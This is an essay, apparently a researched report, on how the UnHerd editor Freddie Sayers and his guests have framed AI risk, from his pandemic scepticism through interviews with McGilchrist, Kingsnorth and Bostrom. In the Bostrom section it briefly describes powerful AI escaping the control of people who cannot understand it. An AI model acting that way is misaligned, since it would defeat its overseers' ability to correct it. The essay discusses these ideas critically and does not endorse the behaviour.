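# How Freddie Sayers has framed AI risk

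## Sayers, UnHerd and the distrust of expert consensus

Freddie Sayers is a British journalist and media executive who edits the online magazine UnHerd and hosts its main interview programme. Since 2023 he has asked guests on the programme about artificial intelligence, including whether it could wipe out the human race. Researchers call such a danger an existential risk, meaning one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. For AI, this fear is mostly about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task.

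Sayers already distrusted expert consensus when he came to AI risk. He had quarrelled with official science and Facebook during the pandemic, and he fought with a disinformation-rating body in 2024. Each time he drew much the same lesson, that institutions treat open questions as settled and then punish people who keep asking them. The lesson does not apply neatly to AI, because people who warn of extinction can be seen as either the establishment or its dissidents.

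Sayers is an insider who worked in politics and polling before opinion journalism. The HowTheLightGetsIn festival describes him as a former pollster who founded PoliticsHome, a Westminster news site, then joined the polling company YouGov and became its Editor-in-Chief. The conservative activist Tim Montgomerie started UnHerd in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *UnHerd*, and Sayers joined as executive editor two years later. He is now its Editor-in-Chief and CEO of the media company OQS Media. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's *Freddie Sayers*, a 2026 speaker profile, also lists him as publisher of The Spectator and Apollo. Sir Paul Marshall, a former Liberal Democrat donor, owns both UnHerd and The Spectator. His rise as a "right-wing media tycoon" is the subject of the London Review of Books' *making media great again*.

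UnHerd's *Our Mission* defines the magazine's purpose as opposing conformity and describes establishment opinion as "quick to form a consensus and intimidate dissent into silence". A consensus here is the position that leading institutions present as settled, whether or not the evidence settles it. The editors add that they are "not interested in contrarianism", and they are also wary of anti-establishment voices, which they see hardening into tribes of their own. These principles don't determine an editor's view of AI risk, because he must first decide which side is conforming.

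### An inquiry into the pandemic

The interview programme began in 2020 as LockdownTV, a YouTube series. UnHerd describes it as "an inquiry into the pandemic" that later broadened into free speech, science and meaning. According to Wikipedia, it had 2.2 million views in the month to 18 May 2020. Episodes were long conversations, usually with one guest, and many guests departed from the view that most experts, officials or major media accepted.

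In January 2021, Sayers explained his approach in the essay *We need Scepticism more than ever*. The "lockdown sceptics" had made claims about the virus that turned out to be false, and their critics were enjoying seeing them proved wrong. Sayers agreed that people should answer for their predictions, but he objected that the critics now used one label for conspiracy-minded pundits, credentialed scientists with a different plan and intellectuals worried about civil liberties. His model was the philosopher David Hume, who wanted inquirers to advance by "timorous and sure steps" and to review their conclusions often.

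Sayers defended Sunetra Gupta, an Oxford epidemiologist who co-wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed protecting the vulnerable while everyone else resumed normal life. He conceded that perhaps she should not have speculated so specifically about the death rate on his programme, and that she might have warned viewers the epidemic could return in winter. But he wrote that she was a scientist interpreting the data she had, and that the abuse she received would deter others from dissenting.

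One passage in the essay is relevant to AI, though Sayers was not thinking of AI when he wrote it. He granted that countries that presumed the worst about the virus and acted at once had generally come through best, but he called the same approach, as a general lesson for government, "a terrifying new direction". The case for acting early on existential risk also calls for presuming the worst and moving before the evidence is complete. On Sayers's reasoning, a policy can work against a particular threat and still set a bad precedent, because emergency powers tend to outlive the emergency. He took the point about emergency powers from Adam Wagner, a human rights lawyer he had just interviewed, who accepted that the virus justified emergency action.

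He also often invited forecasters back to discuss their predictions. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate, had predicted that the American epidemic would end in August 2020, and when it did not, Sayers asked him to explain why. Johan Giesecke, once Sweden's state epidemiologist, had said that differences in national death rates would "come out in the wash". When he returned a year later, in April 2021, he was "notably more cautious", according to UnHerd's podcast catalogue. In July 2021 Sayers also questioned Mike Tildesley, who sat on the government's modelling committee, about a forecast of more than 600 hospital admissions a day when the actual number was just over 250.

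Inviting forecasters back a year later to review their predictions is a good habit, but it can't test a forecast of human extinction. People can check a pandemic forecast within months. If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to review it, and if nothing has happened, the forecaster can say that the danger still lies ahead.

By November 2025 Sayers's tone had hardened. He responded to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's newly published second report with a video, *The Covid inquiry is a disgrace* (2025). UnHerd describes him as "tearing apart the official narrative" of an 800-page report that found Britain's only mistake was not locking down sooner. UnHerd also points to a missing chapter on Sweden, which avoided mandatory lockdowns, and to the harm done to children, and asks whether the inquiry is "an establishment whitewash". According to a timecoded outline on VoiceRank, which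 hosts machine transcripts, Sayers spent the last four minutes on groupthink and herd mentality.

The description is unfair to the report, and "only mistake" is wrong. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, did conclude that lockdown should have come a week earlier, and she cited modelling that attributed about 23,000 first-wave deaths in England to the delay. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) also lists among her key findings one on the point Sayers cares about most: all four UK governments failed to scrutinise the wider harms of lockdown, including school closures. She added that earlier, milder restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

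His side has a better case against the 23,000 figure. An article from the magazine's newsroom, which Sayers did not sign, cited a meta-analysis in which lockdowns cut Covid deaths by just over 3% on average, and a study in *Health Economics* that found no lower excess deaths in countries that acted earlier (UnHerd, 2025). Cross-country averages cannot show what locking down a week earlier would have done in England in March 2020, but they give fair reason to doubt so large a number. By this stage, though, the caution Hume advised is harder to see. Sayers also brought back Gupta as "an old friend of the show", and in UnHerd's *The lost lessons of lockdown* (2025) she called the inquiry's conclusion an "insult" to the public's intelligence.

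### Who decides what is false

Sayers's other pandemic quarrel was about who decides what is true. *How Facebook censored the lab leak theory* (Sayers, 2021) describes two announcements that the company made on a single day in May. Facebook said it would stop removing claims that Covid-19 was man-made, and that it would reduce the reach of everything posted by people who repeatedly shared material its fact-checkers had rated false. It was therefore widening the penalties for sharing falsehoods just as it reversed itself on what counted as false. Sayers argued that an elected government that made such an error would face an inquiry and calls for resignations, whereas Facebook answered to nobody.

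Sayers accepted the removal of posts that directly incite violence and saw a case for restricting "outlandish medical quackery", but he rejected rulings on controversies that were still developing, writing that truth in science and politics "is always evolving". He also opposed making social networks liable as publishers because lawyers would then censor more.

The argument is stronger than some of the evidence Sayers gave for it. The 50 million warning labels he cited covered all kinds of Covid content in April 2020, not just the laboratory theory. He reminded readers that Facebook had put a warning on an UnHerd article by the reporter Ian Birrell, but left out that the company had removed the warning the next morning and said it was "very sorry". An update to a piece by Sayers (2021) had recorded both facts in February. Facebook's reversal on the laboratory theory showed that the company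 had closed the question too early, but not that the virus came from a laboratory.

Three years later, in *Inside the disinformation industry*, Sayers (2024) investigated the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British non-profit set up in 2018 to cut off advertising income to sites that spread disinformation. He came across it by accident. Mediaite's *Elon Musk Calls For Disinformation Non-Profit To Be ‘Shut Down’* recounts that UnHerd's advertising agencies could not understand why the site earned so little from such a large audience, until one of them found that the software company Oracle had flagged it based on GDI data.

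UnHerd contracts with an advertising agency, which uses Grapeshot, a platform owned by Oracle, to pick suitable websites for each campaign automatically. Grapeshot uses the GDI's data about "brand safety" and places very few advertisements on sites that the GDI scores poorly. Advertisers don't have to read a site, or even know that it has been excluded. Sayers put UnHerd's advertising revenue at between 2% and 6% of what would normally be expected for an audience of its size. The figure is his own, and he gave no breakdown.

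In January 2024, after repeated requests from UnHerd, the GDI said in an email that its team had reviewed the site again and would not change the rating, because UnHerd continued to carry "anti-LGBTQI+ narratives". It cited the philosopher Kathleen Stock, the campaigner Julie Bindel and the writer Debbie Hayton, who is transgender. Sayers replied that British law protects gender-critical beliefs (roughly, that biological sex is real and matters) and that most of the population holds them.

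The email reflected a change in how the GDI defined disinformation. It had first defined the term as deliberately false content designed to deceive, but later widened it to include "adversarial narratives", stories that may be true but that set people against a person, group or institution. Clare Melford, the GDI's co-founder, defended the change in a 2021 talk at the London School of Economics, saying, "Something can be factually accurate but still extremely harmful". She told EU DisinfoLab, for *The many faces fighting disinformation*, that disinformation damages society's ability to deal with any global issue. Sayers's article includes no comment from the GDI on the investigation itself, so its position has to be taken from the email and Melford's talk.

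The reply has some merit, since a brand may well not want its name beside a hostile article, true or false, and a company can honestly sell advice about that. But the word "disinformation" is a problem because readers take it to mean that somebody lied, and the GDI did not allege any false statement in its email about UnHerd.

Sayers's favourite contrast is with NewsGuard, a rival agency that gave UnHerd a trust rating of 92.5%, ahead of the New York Times at 87.5%. He took the difference between the agencies' ratings as proof that such ratings are arbitrary, but it may only show that they measure different things. He also faulted Melford for her account of a Spanish-language article about vaccinated people who had died of the Delta variant. She called its claim that they made up a third of British deaths "clearly untrue", when official data put the fully vaccinated at 12 of 42, or 29%. A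 correction to his own piece then undermined the example, because Melford had misread the headline, which said two thirds. That figure was false, so she was right to distrust the article, though not for the reason she gave.

Sayers's claim about public money was weaker. The GDI had received £2.6 million from the British government, and he wrote in April 2024 that ministers continued to fund it. Mediaite's *UK Government Pulls Plug On Funding For Global Disinformation Index* quotes a letter from David Cameron, then Foreign Secretary, who responded to a colleague's concerns by saying that his department had not funded the GDI since 2023. UnHerd's *Global Disinformation Index removes funders from website* (2024) reported that the GDI took several funders' names off its website in May.

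Sayers argued that incentives drove the growth of efforts to combat disinformation. Alarm over disinformation took off after Donald Trump's victory in 2016 and grew again during Covid. Companies and governments had to show that they were doing something, which created "a marketplace" for organisations that claimed to detect disinformation. He concluded that these efforts were becoming worse than the problem, because they lent weight to the suspicion that governments and corporations were colluding to censor. He made this argument to a House of Lords committee, and in *The disinformation movement* (2024) he called for an end to funding for the "disinformation industry", his label for the bodies that rate news outlets for false or harmful content and so affect their advertising income. Asking who gains from a fear is reasonable, but the answer does not show whether the fear is justified, because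 people also profit from protecting others against real dangers.

AI plays a small part in the affair. Melford explained that people rate the larger sites while software rates most of the rest, using a separate machine-learning classifier for each adversarial narrative. The danger of software sorting opinion on an institution's behalf could fit readily into Sayers's existing worries, much more naturally than the danger of extinction.

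### Reading an interviewer's questions

Nothing suggests that Sayers was discussing AI on the programme much before 2023. UnHerd's podcast catalogue describes the episodes from November 2020 to early April 2022 and a handful of older ones, and none of those descriptions mentions AI. They are summaries, so they could have left out a passing remark. Some guests came from circles where AI risk was already being discussed, such as the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped inspire effective altruism, but the descriptions of their interviews cover other subjects.

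In 2021, Sayers's programme gave a sympathetic hearing to a warning about human extinction and, within eight months, to a critic of climate alarm. In March, under the headline "Spermageddon: are humans going extinct?", it featured the epidemiologist Shanna Swan, whose book warned that sperm counts could reach zero by 2045. According to the description, some will find her argument "a little too extreme", but she is worth hearing out. The guest in November was Bjorn Lomborg, who thinks climate change is a real problem but panic about it is counter-productive. The description of that episode opens with weary references to "disaster scenarios" and "our species' imminent demise".

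A question from Sayers is weak evidence of what he believes, because an interviewer also asks questions to draw the guest out, voice an objection or speak for a puzzled audience. If his questions about lockdowns were read as his own views, they would put him on both sides of the debate. He put it to Fredrik Elgh, a Swedish virologist who wanted a tough lockdown, that this would mean lockdowns on and off until the vaccine arrived. He also pressed Jay Bhattacharya, a co-author of the Great Barrington Declaration, on what would have happened if governments had followed it.

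We can learn a little more from Sayers's choice of guests and headlines, which shows what he thinks deserves an hour of attention. The catalogue has more critics of Covid restrictions than defenders, which matches the opinions he published. A question is also stronger evidence of his views when there is no guest to answer it. For example, the description of a video with "disgrace" in its title includes the question "Is the inquiry an establishment whitewash?", which is hardly neutral in that context.

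The best evidence is what Sayers asserts in his own name, and he has been outspoken on subjects he cares about. His UnHerd author page, *Freddie Sayers*, lists articles from November 2020 to July 2026, including "The Covid tiers can't go soon enough" and "Why Plan B is a mistake", both against government restrictions. No headline on the page mentions artificial intelligence.

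## 2023 and 2024: AI as a question of technology and power

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made AI everyday news within months. In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned in Time magazine that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The historian Niall Ferguson opened *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them* with that prediction and told readers that Yudkowsky was "not some random Cassandra".

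Sayers also approached AI through concerns that do not depend on a machine that could kill everyone. During 2023 he interviewed the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, the writer Paul Kingsnorth and the economist Yanis Varoufakis. McGilchrist and Kingsnorth regard AI as the product of a mechanical way of seeing the world, while Varoufakis worries about the companies that own the algorithms.

### A mechanical way of seeing

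Sayers was using this sort of language before any of the three arrived. In early April 2023 he interviewed the singer Nick Cave at the UnHerd Club, the magazine's events venue. In the transcript, UnHerd's *Nick Cave on Christ and the Devil* (2023), he suggests that Cave's churchgoing and his early punk songs were one long rebellion against a secular world in which, in Sayers's phrase, "everything is just a machine".

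Sayers asked Cave whether his songs had a life of their own and whether he needed freedom to write them, but not whether a machine could write one. Cave would have been a good person to ask about AI. Two weeks earlier, Longreads' *Nick Cave on the Fragility of Life* (2023) had recommended an interview in which he discussed ChatGPT and argued that art comes from human limitations and frailties.

McGilchrist came to the club on 20 April. He made his name with *The Master and His Emissary* (2009), a book about the two halves of the brain. As Prospect summarises it, Western culture has swung between a left-hemisphere approach to the world, which prizes order, control and bureaucracy, and a right-hemisphere one, which is more open to experience, change and empathy. He told Sayers that the left hemisphere had never been so dominant.

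Sayers then asked, "Do you think technology has something to do with that?" McGilchrist said it definitely did. In UnHerd's transcript, he argues that the growing sophistication of machines, and the feeling of power they give, has pushed people into a narrow idea of reason as a set of procedures "such as a computer could follow". He thought that people had gained power but not wisdom, and he compared the result to giving machine guns to toddlers.

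Sayers didn't follow up on the machines. He asked instead about matters that had interested him during the pandemic, including how to treat dissenters, when science turns into "scientism", and why McGilchrist had written an appendix on being sceptical of public science. Thinking machines came up again only when McGilchrist said, unprompted, that they "can't think at all" and merely process information very fast.

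McGilchrist makes his case against AI more fully in an essay that began as a lecture to an AI conference in Amsterdam in 2022. Mind Matters' *Is AI the Triumph of Left-Brained Thinking?* (2024) quotes the essay. He argues that the left hemisphere manipulates symbols that stand for experience, while the right is in touch with experience itself, including the body, the emotions and everything people leave unspoken. In his view, AI has only the symbols, so it lacks the sense of how context or scale can change everything, which moral decisions depend on. He also argues that people come to resemble such machines as they spend more of their lives dealing with them.

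The last step is the most persuasive, because anyone who has argued with an automated phone line has felt the pull. The rest depends on an analogy. A program that manipulates symbols may resemble McGilchrist's left hemisphere, but we can't infer from the resemblance how capable the program could become, and the resemblance doesn't make it safe. A system that is very good at getting results and has no sense of "other values" is close to what Yudkowsky fears.

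Sayers came closest to challenging McGilchrist when he asked how to distinguish wise dissenters from "kooks". It was a good question, but McGilchrist barely answered it. He agreed that having a different view doesn't make a person wise, then said that wise people do hold views very different from those that schools and the media instil. Sayers then moved on. Later he asked whether this civilisation could still be put right. McGilchrist thought it "extremely unlikely" to survive, though life of some kind would continue, and he recommended humility and prayer. Sayers then turned to questions.

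UnHerd's headline for the conversation, preserved in Upcarta's listing as *Left-brain thinking will destroy civilisation* (2023), was as apocalyptic as anything about AI that spring. The conversation shows that Sayers could give a prediction of ruin a friendly hearing. But McGilchrist gave no date or number, so Sayers could not hold him to one as he had held the epidemiologists to theirs.

Kingsnorth followed on 22 May. He is a former environmental activist, a convert to Orthodox Christianity and a regular UnHerd contributor. "The Machine" is his name for the technological and commercial order that he thinks is displacing human ways of life. UnHerd's advertisement for the event, *Resisting the machine* (2023), took his side by asking how normal people can resist "the increasingly technocratic and soulless nature of human life", which assumes that life is getting more soulless.

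On the night, Kingsnorth said that environmentalism had once opposed the Machine but had since been absorbed by it. He said the people who built the digital economy knew the system they had made was addictive. On AI, he cited Ray Kurzweil, the Google engineer and futurist, who answered "Not yet" when asked whether God existed. Kingsnorth explained that "he's building God". He also saw the Machine at work in the pandemic, when the "machine-like" response was to shut people in, monitor them and issue them with digital IDs.

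UnHerd (2023) lists AI among the subjects that Kingsnorth and Sayers discussed, but its write-up quotes only Kingsnorth, so it is unclear what Sayers asked him about AI or whether he questioned any of Kingsnorth's claims. The passage on the pandemic was close to Sayers's own complaints about lockdown.

Kingsnorth and McGilchrist share a complaint but disagree about what a computer is. The New Atlantis' *The Cassandra of ‘The Machine’* quotes an essay in which Kingsnorth describes computers, and AI in particular, as "a body beginning to come to life". McGilchrist thinks there is no being inside the machine, while Kingsnorth thinks there may be. Kingsnorth distrusts revolutions, and rather than call for the project to be stopped by law, he told the UnHerd audience to work on the spirit first and to live simply, close to nature. He sees the danger as religious, and he and Sayers (2025) returned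 to that theme in *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?*

### Who owns the algorithm

Varoufakis, a left-wing economist who was Greece's finance minister during the 2015 debt crisis, came on the programme in October 2023 with a new book, *Technofeudalism*. In it he argues that capitalism has already ended. Under capitalism, firms profit by producing things and selling them in a market. Feudal lords instead collected rent from everyone who worked on their land. Varoufakis thinks the big technology platforms have replaced markets with similar private domains. For example, traders who sell through Amazon pay it for access to customers.

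Algorithms make the domain work. Carole Cadwalladr (2023), in *Long interview with Carole Cadwalladr, for the Observer/Guardian, on my Technofeudalism*, reports Varoufakis's picture of a town run by an algorithm that belongs to a man called Jeff. The algorithm decides what each passer-by sees. Varoufakis calls the platforms' users "cloud serfs", because every search, post and review is unpaid work that improves the owner's system.

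The word "feudalism" may claim too much, since Amazon still has competitors and monopolists collected rents long before they had algorithms. But his point about AI does not depend on the word. Whoever owns the system that chooses what people see can charge everyone who needs to reach them, even if that system is a good recommendation engine and not a superintelligence.

UnHerd (2023) released the interview as a video with a short summary, which lists its subjects as the return of feudalism, the problem with globalism and the European migrant crisis. The summary does not list AI as a subject or include any of Sayers's questions. He chose to give the thesis a hearing, but it would be unwise to infer more about his views from this. The magazine was still interested a year later, when it held an evening with Varoufakis called *Overthrow the Big Tech tyrants* (UnHerd, 2024). The event description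 does not name an interviewer.

Sayers's own words are easier to find in his conversation that same week with the philosopher Matthew Crawford (2023). They met in Oakland after Crawford rode in one of San Francisco's driverless cars, probably the most visible use of AI on any street at the time. UnHerd introduced the interview as partly about "Silicon Valley's threat to human freedom", although Sayers opened with London's 20mph speed limits and its charge on polluting vehicles.

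Later he observed that these technologies were "already everywhere" and asked, "How can we resist without simply being Luddite or reactionary?" The question presupposes that people should resist. He may have been speaking for his audience, as interviewers do, but he used "we" unprompted, and this is the closest he came to taking a side in his questions from this period. Crawford replied that most people feel resistance is futile, then described San Franciscans disabling driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them.

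Crawford was as hostile to government as to the companies. In UnHerd's transcript, he accuses a "party-state" of capturing transport and energy policy. Varoufakis wants to take power away from the billionaires, whereas Crawford's complaint would apply equally if a ministry ran the cars. Sayers interviewed both men within days of each other, which suggests that he was more interested in control itself than in a left-wing or right-wing account of who has it.

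### Florence Read and the extinction argument

UnHerd did cover the argument that AI could cause human extinction, but Florence Read, who also presents for the programme, conducted the interview instead of Sayers. In November 2023, she asked Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, what existential risk meant, how close AI was to escaping human control, and whether it could become "a bad actor on its own".

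Bostrom answered the last question by describing the alignment problem, which is how to make sure a very powerful AI system does what its builders intend. In UnHerd's transcript, he explains that the hard part is finding a method that keeps working once the system is smarter than the people checking it. By then they may not understand what it is doing or why, and they might have to get the method right on the first try.

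This fear differs in kind from those of Sayers's guests. If engineers solved the alignment problem, so that every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, Yudkowsky would lose his main reason to expect that everyone will die. Varoufakis would be more alarmed, because Jeff Bezos would then have a perfectly obedient superintelligence. McGilchrist and Kingsnorth would take little comfort, since they object to the way of life that produces such machines, and an obedient one might spread it faster. Even if governments broke up Amazon and Google and everyone moved closer to nature, a laboratory could still build a system that it couldn't control.

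The fears overlap in one case. Existential risk includes permanent ruin short of extinction, and Bostrom's example was a global surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow. He thought AI would help to build one because it could infer each citizen's opinion of the government from their messages and then write persuasion tailored to them. Someone who worries only about concentrated power can therefore come to worry about existential risk without believing in a rogue machine.

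UnHerd titled the podcast of the interview "How AI will lead to tyranny". Bostrom had said only that it might, and he had treated alignment as a separate danger. The title focused on the danger most familiar to UnHerd's audience. There is no sign that Sayers wrote the title, so it isn't evidence of his view. It also leaves out Bostrom's new worry that people might become too afraid of AI. "People like to move in herds," he told Read, and he could imagine a stampede against AI that ended in a permanent ban. He still wanted slightly more concern than there was in 2023.

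Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described the extinction warning that October as the loudest of several competing views, alongside others that approached AI through ethics, security or economics. Sayers may have turned to other views simply because Kingsnorth already wrote for the magazine and Varoufakis had a book to promote. Distrust of groupthink might instead have led him away from the loudest view, but that is a guess about his motive.

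Read's two other AI interviews had less to do with extinction. In May 2023 she interviewed the computer scientist Jaron Lanier for "How humanity can defeat AI", and they discussed where the technology was going and, as UnHerd puts it, whether humans or the machines "are the problem". In February 2024 the journalist Lee Fang told her about his testimony to Congress on AI-powered censorship. Read did this interview even though the subject was much closer to the work of Sayers, who was about to publish his investigation of the disinformation raters.

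UnHerd's podcast catalogue partly supports the idea that Read covered technology while Sayers covered politics. Read also interviewed Brett Scott about the cashless society and Jonathan Haidt about smartphones, while Sayers spent most of these two years on Ukraine, Gaza and elections. But Sayers interviewed Chris Miller, the historian of the computer chip industry, in March 2023. None of the catalogue's descriptions of Sayers's episodes from 2023 or 2024 mentions AI, even for the Kingsnorth evening, although UnHerd's write-up of that event put AI first among the subjects.

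Sayers was still interested in exaggerated alarm. In September 2023 the climate scientist Patrick Brown told him why Brown had designed his research "to sound catastrophic". Sayers could have asked an AI researcher about the temptation to exaggerate, or asked Ferguson why he had taken Yudkowsky so seriously. Ferguson came on the programme in July 2024, but UnHerd billed the conversation as being about "populism and its discontents".

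## 2025: superintelligence, the Antichrist and everyday control

AI first appears in the descriptions of Sayers's episodes in January 2025, as business news. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI app, had set off a fall in share prices, and according to UnHerd's podcast catalogue he asked two economists whether a crash was coming. In June he talked to Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy at Princeton, about China's rise in AI, robotics and electric cars. Neither description mentions danger from the technology itself.

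Superintelligence came up when Kingsnorth returned to the UnHerd Club on 23 September to launch his book *Against the Machine*. Three days later, UnHerd published an edited transcript under Sayers's byline, headlined "Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?" Other people were also using the word "Antichrist" that year, and not always about machines. Woodhouse, in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, mentions that Thiel, a technology investor, had applied it to the people and forces that oppose technological progress.

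### Hype or a demon

Before AI came up, Sayers said that people had yearned for a purer past since Ovid, and asked whether Kingsnorth was "simply today's version" or whether something new was going on. Kingsnorth agreed that every period had the usual human problems, but argued that modern life uproots the people, place, prayer and past on which most cultures had rested. Sayers's sceptical question is a good one, and it applies to warnings about AI as well. A long run of false alarms should lower our confidence in the next warning, though it is weak evidence about a kind of machine that nobody has built before.

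Sayers then said that everyone was used to complaints about screen time, but that Kingsnorth seemed to see modern technology, "perhaps culminating in AI", as "a kind of evil force or spirit".

Kingsnorth answered by pointing to Silicon Valley, where he said the people trying to build superhuman intelligence talk like prophets. He also retold the Kurzweil story. Many of the warnings that AI could destroy humanity came from the people creating it. He cited the journalist Ezra Klein, who had asked some of them why they carried on. By Kingsnorth's account, they had no answer beyond a feeling that they were responsible for ushering a new being into the world. He compared them to Adam and Eve taking the fruit to become gods.

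The point about the builders deserved more time. A company has an obvious reason to hide the dangers of its product, so a warning from inside the industry carries some weight. But saying that a product might end the world also makes it sound very powerful, which appeals to investors. Sayers had asked who gained from the fear of disinformation, and he could have asked the same about the fear of AI.

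Sayers then asked Kingsnorth whether this was "just the excitable rhetoric of Silicon Valley technicians" or whether he thought some external force was at work. Kingsnorth said that as a Christian he believed in external forces of evil, but that it was "very easy to predict the rise of the Antichrist every five minutes". He said he had an intuition and wasn't trying to prove anything.

Sayers pressed Kingsnorth, pointing out that the book does use the name Antichrist and reading back its description of the machines as a body "beginning to come to life". "I'll stand by that," Kingsnorth said, but he then softened the claim. He didn't know whether the mind in question was the Antichrist, a man or something demonic, and he wasn't sure that humans could create a mind at all.

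This was good interviewing because it showed how much of the claim was feeling. But Sayers had offered only two possibilities, that the engineers were exaggerating or that a spirit was entering the world through their machines. The exchange left out Yudkowsky's argument, which does not depend on religion, that engineers will lose control of a machine more capable than they are.

Kingsnorth finished with something close to a forecast. "Let's just see what happens over the next five years," he said. Either AI would be a bubble that burst, and people had made a fuss about nothing, or the world would be moving into "very uncharted territory". The five years end in September 2030, but the forecast is hard to test. A bubble can burst even when the technology works, as happened with the internet in the dotcom crash of 2000, and almost anything could count as uncharted territory. Sayers didn't ask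 Kingsnorth what would prove him wrong, and offered to move from "the perilous topic of the Antichrist" to the culture wars.

He also left several factual claims unchallenged. Kingsnorth said that "superintelligent AIs" were being created, that nobody really knew how they worked, that they were already talking to each other in ways people couldn't understand, and that they were persuading teenagers to kill themselves. Companies were trying to build superintelligence, but none had it in September 2025. Researchers struggle to explain why a large AI model gives the answers it does. Kingsnorth gave no example of AIs talking in ways people couldn't understand. Parents had sued two AI companies over the suicides of teenagers, so the last claim had some basis, although these were allegations.

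The Machine is an awkward concept for thinking about superintelligence because Kingsnorth sees it nearly everywhere. In the interview, he applies the term to the QR codes on café tables and to the modern West as a whole, and he borrows the critic Lewis Mumford's idea that Egypt under the pharaohs was the first machine society, with slaves as its parts. A review in The New Atlantis calls his critique "frustratingly broad" but adds that this doesn't make him wrong. The critique may well be right about why people build such things, but it doesn't help anyone tell a dispiriting technology from a lethal one.

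### Bombing the data centres

Kingsnorth himself brought the conversation back to AI by mentioning Yudkowsky, whom he called "a mad Silicon Valley eccentric". According to Kingsnorth, Yudkowsky thinks that if anyone is developing AI, "you need to bomb the data centres of that country" and destroy its electricity network. He also described Yudkowsky as a kind of Silicon Valley version of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

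Yudkowsky's actual proposal, in his 2023 Time article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, was that governments should shut down every large cluster of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. They would cap the computing power that anyone, including armies, could use to train a system, and lower the cap as training methods improved. They would also track every GPU sold and make international agreements to stop the work from moving abroad. Finally, if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the others should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

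Kingsnorth left out the agreement and the limit to large clusters, and he added the electricity network, which Yudkowsky's passage on enforcement doesn't mention. But he was right that the plan could mean bombing a country that had agreed to nothing. When readers of the Effective Altruism Forum debated *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one objected for this reason, saying the plan went considerably beyond an enforceable treaty.

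The comparison with Kaczynski is much worse. Kaczynski posted home-made bombs to people, killing three, and wanted to bring down industrial society, whereas Yudkowsky wants states to enforce a rule against one technology. Kingsnorth has more in common with Kaczynski's ideas than Yudkowsky does. *Rage Against the Machine*, Kingsnorth's 2023 essay for The Free Press, opens with the line "The internet and its consequences have been a disaster for the human race". Kaczynski's manifesto begins with the same sentence about the Industrial Revolution.

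Sayers didn't correct the account of Yudkowsky, but he pointed out that the bombing was in the book too, and that although Kingsnorth wasn't explicitly calling for it, "you're not not calling for it". Kingsnorth replied that bombing data centres would be "a good idea" if they were being used to develop superhuman AI, but that somebody would always build more unless people changed their way of seeing. He said people use the same argument against Yudkowsky. That is an odd objection to Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban, backed by air strikes, precisely because somebody else would otherwise build superhuman AI.

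Sayers pressed again, saying that a much more radical activist was not far beneath the "polite version" of Kingsnorth. He pointed to the book's affection for the Luddites, who smashed looms. Kingsnorth said he was happy to be a Luddite. He had been a road protester at 21 and still more or less believed in non-violent direct action, which he thought could include destroying a technology that would destroy life, "if you're not harming people". Sayers could have asked how someone would bomb a data centre without harming the people who work there.

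Kingsnorth also doubted, on practical grounds, that a global digital system could be shut down, because it has no central computer that "you can just hit with a pickaxe". The only way he saw to do it was to start seeing differently. His point holds for the internet, but less so for superintelligence if Yudkowsky is right that the most powerful systems come out of large computer farms full of chips that governments could count. The two men disagree about whether the danger lies in particular places, where a treaty might work, or in a whole civilisation's habit of mind, in which case a treaty would only delay it. Asked in effect to choose, Kingsnorth wondered aloud whether to bomb data centres or read McGilchrist. "Probably both, but I don't know," he said, and the only thing he firmly committed to was never using an AI.

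Sayers had prepared most carefully to discuss the radical Right. He mentioned a huge march led by the anti-immigration activist Tommy Robinson the week before and suggested that the book could inspire people to join such marches. He noted how often Kingsnorth wrote "indigenous", read out a passage against sending Western schooling, medicines and religion around the world, and asked what he meant. Kingsnorth said that he was attacking global capitalism, that Christian nationalism was "balls", and that anyone who starts talking about racial purity has "been suckered". Sayers tested Kingsnorth's politics, theology and attitude to violence, but accepted his account of AI without challenge.

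### Extinction since 2023

Extinction featured more in this conversation than in the one of May 2023, but Kingsnorth was the one who raised it. UnHerd's (2023) summary of the earlier evening does not mention AI destroying humanity. Its account of AI consists of the Kurzweil story, followed by a longer paragraph on digital IDs and vaccine passports. By 2025 Kingsnorth was talking about machines that could destroy everyone and about the man best known for predicting this. The comparison is rough because the 2023 summary may have left out a passing remark.

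The publicity also changed. UnHerd advertised the 2023 event as a guide to finding meaning in the Machine, without mentioning AI. For its *Against the Machine* (2025), it promised everything "from eco-activism to the AI explosion", and superintelligence came first in the transcript's headline.

Sayers's own questions changed less. In the 2025 transcript he said "AI" once and never mentioned extinction or superintelligence. He asked whether AI was evil, which is a different question from whether it is likely to kill anybody.

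The podcast catalogue lists no interview that autumn with Yudkowsky or his colleague Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had come out a week before the Kingsnorth evening. It also gives no sign that Sayers put Kingsnorth's fears to a sceptic. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed the idea of a robot takeover, came on the programme in early October, but UnHerd's description of that conversation covers cancel culture, universities and the state of democracy.

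### Reading, streets and faces

Three other interviews from the second half of 2025 dealt with more immediate harms, and AI's part in them ranges from slight to central. It is smallest in *Is this the Disenlightenment?* (2025), a discussion of reading that Sayers chaired in August. His guests were James Marriott, a Times columnist who thinks that a "post-literate society" is dawning, and Jared Henderson, a philosopher with a YouTube channel who looks for ways to get people reading again. UnHerd's description of the discussion mentions AI only at the end, in a question about what will become of reading as "AI, smartphones and digital media reshape our minds".

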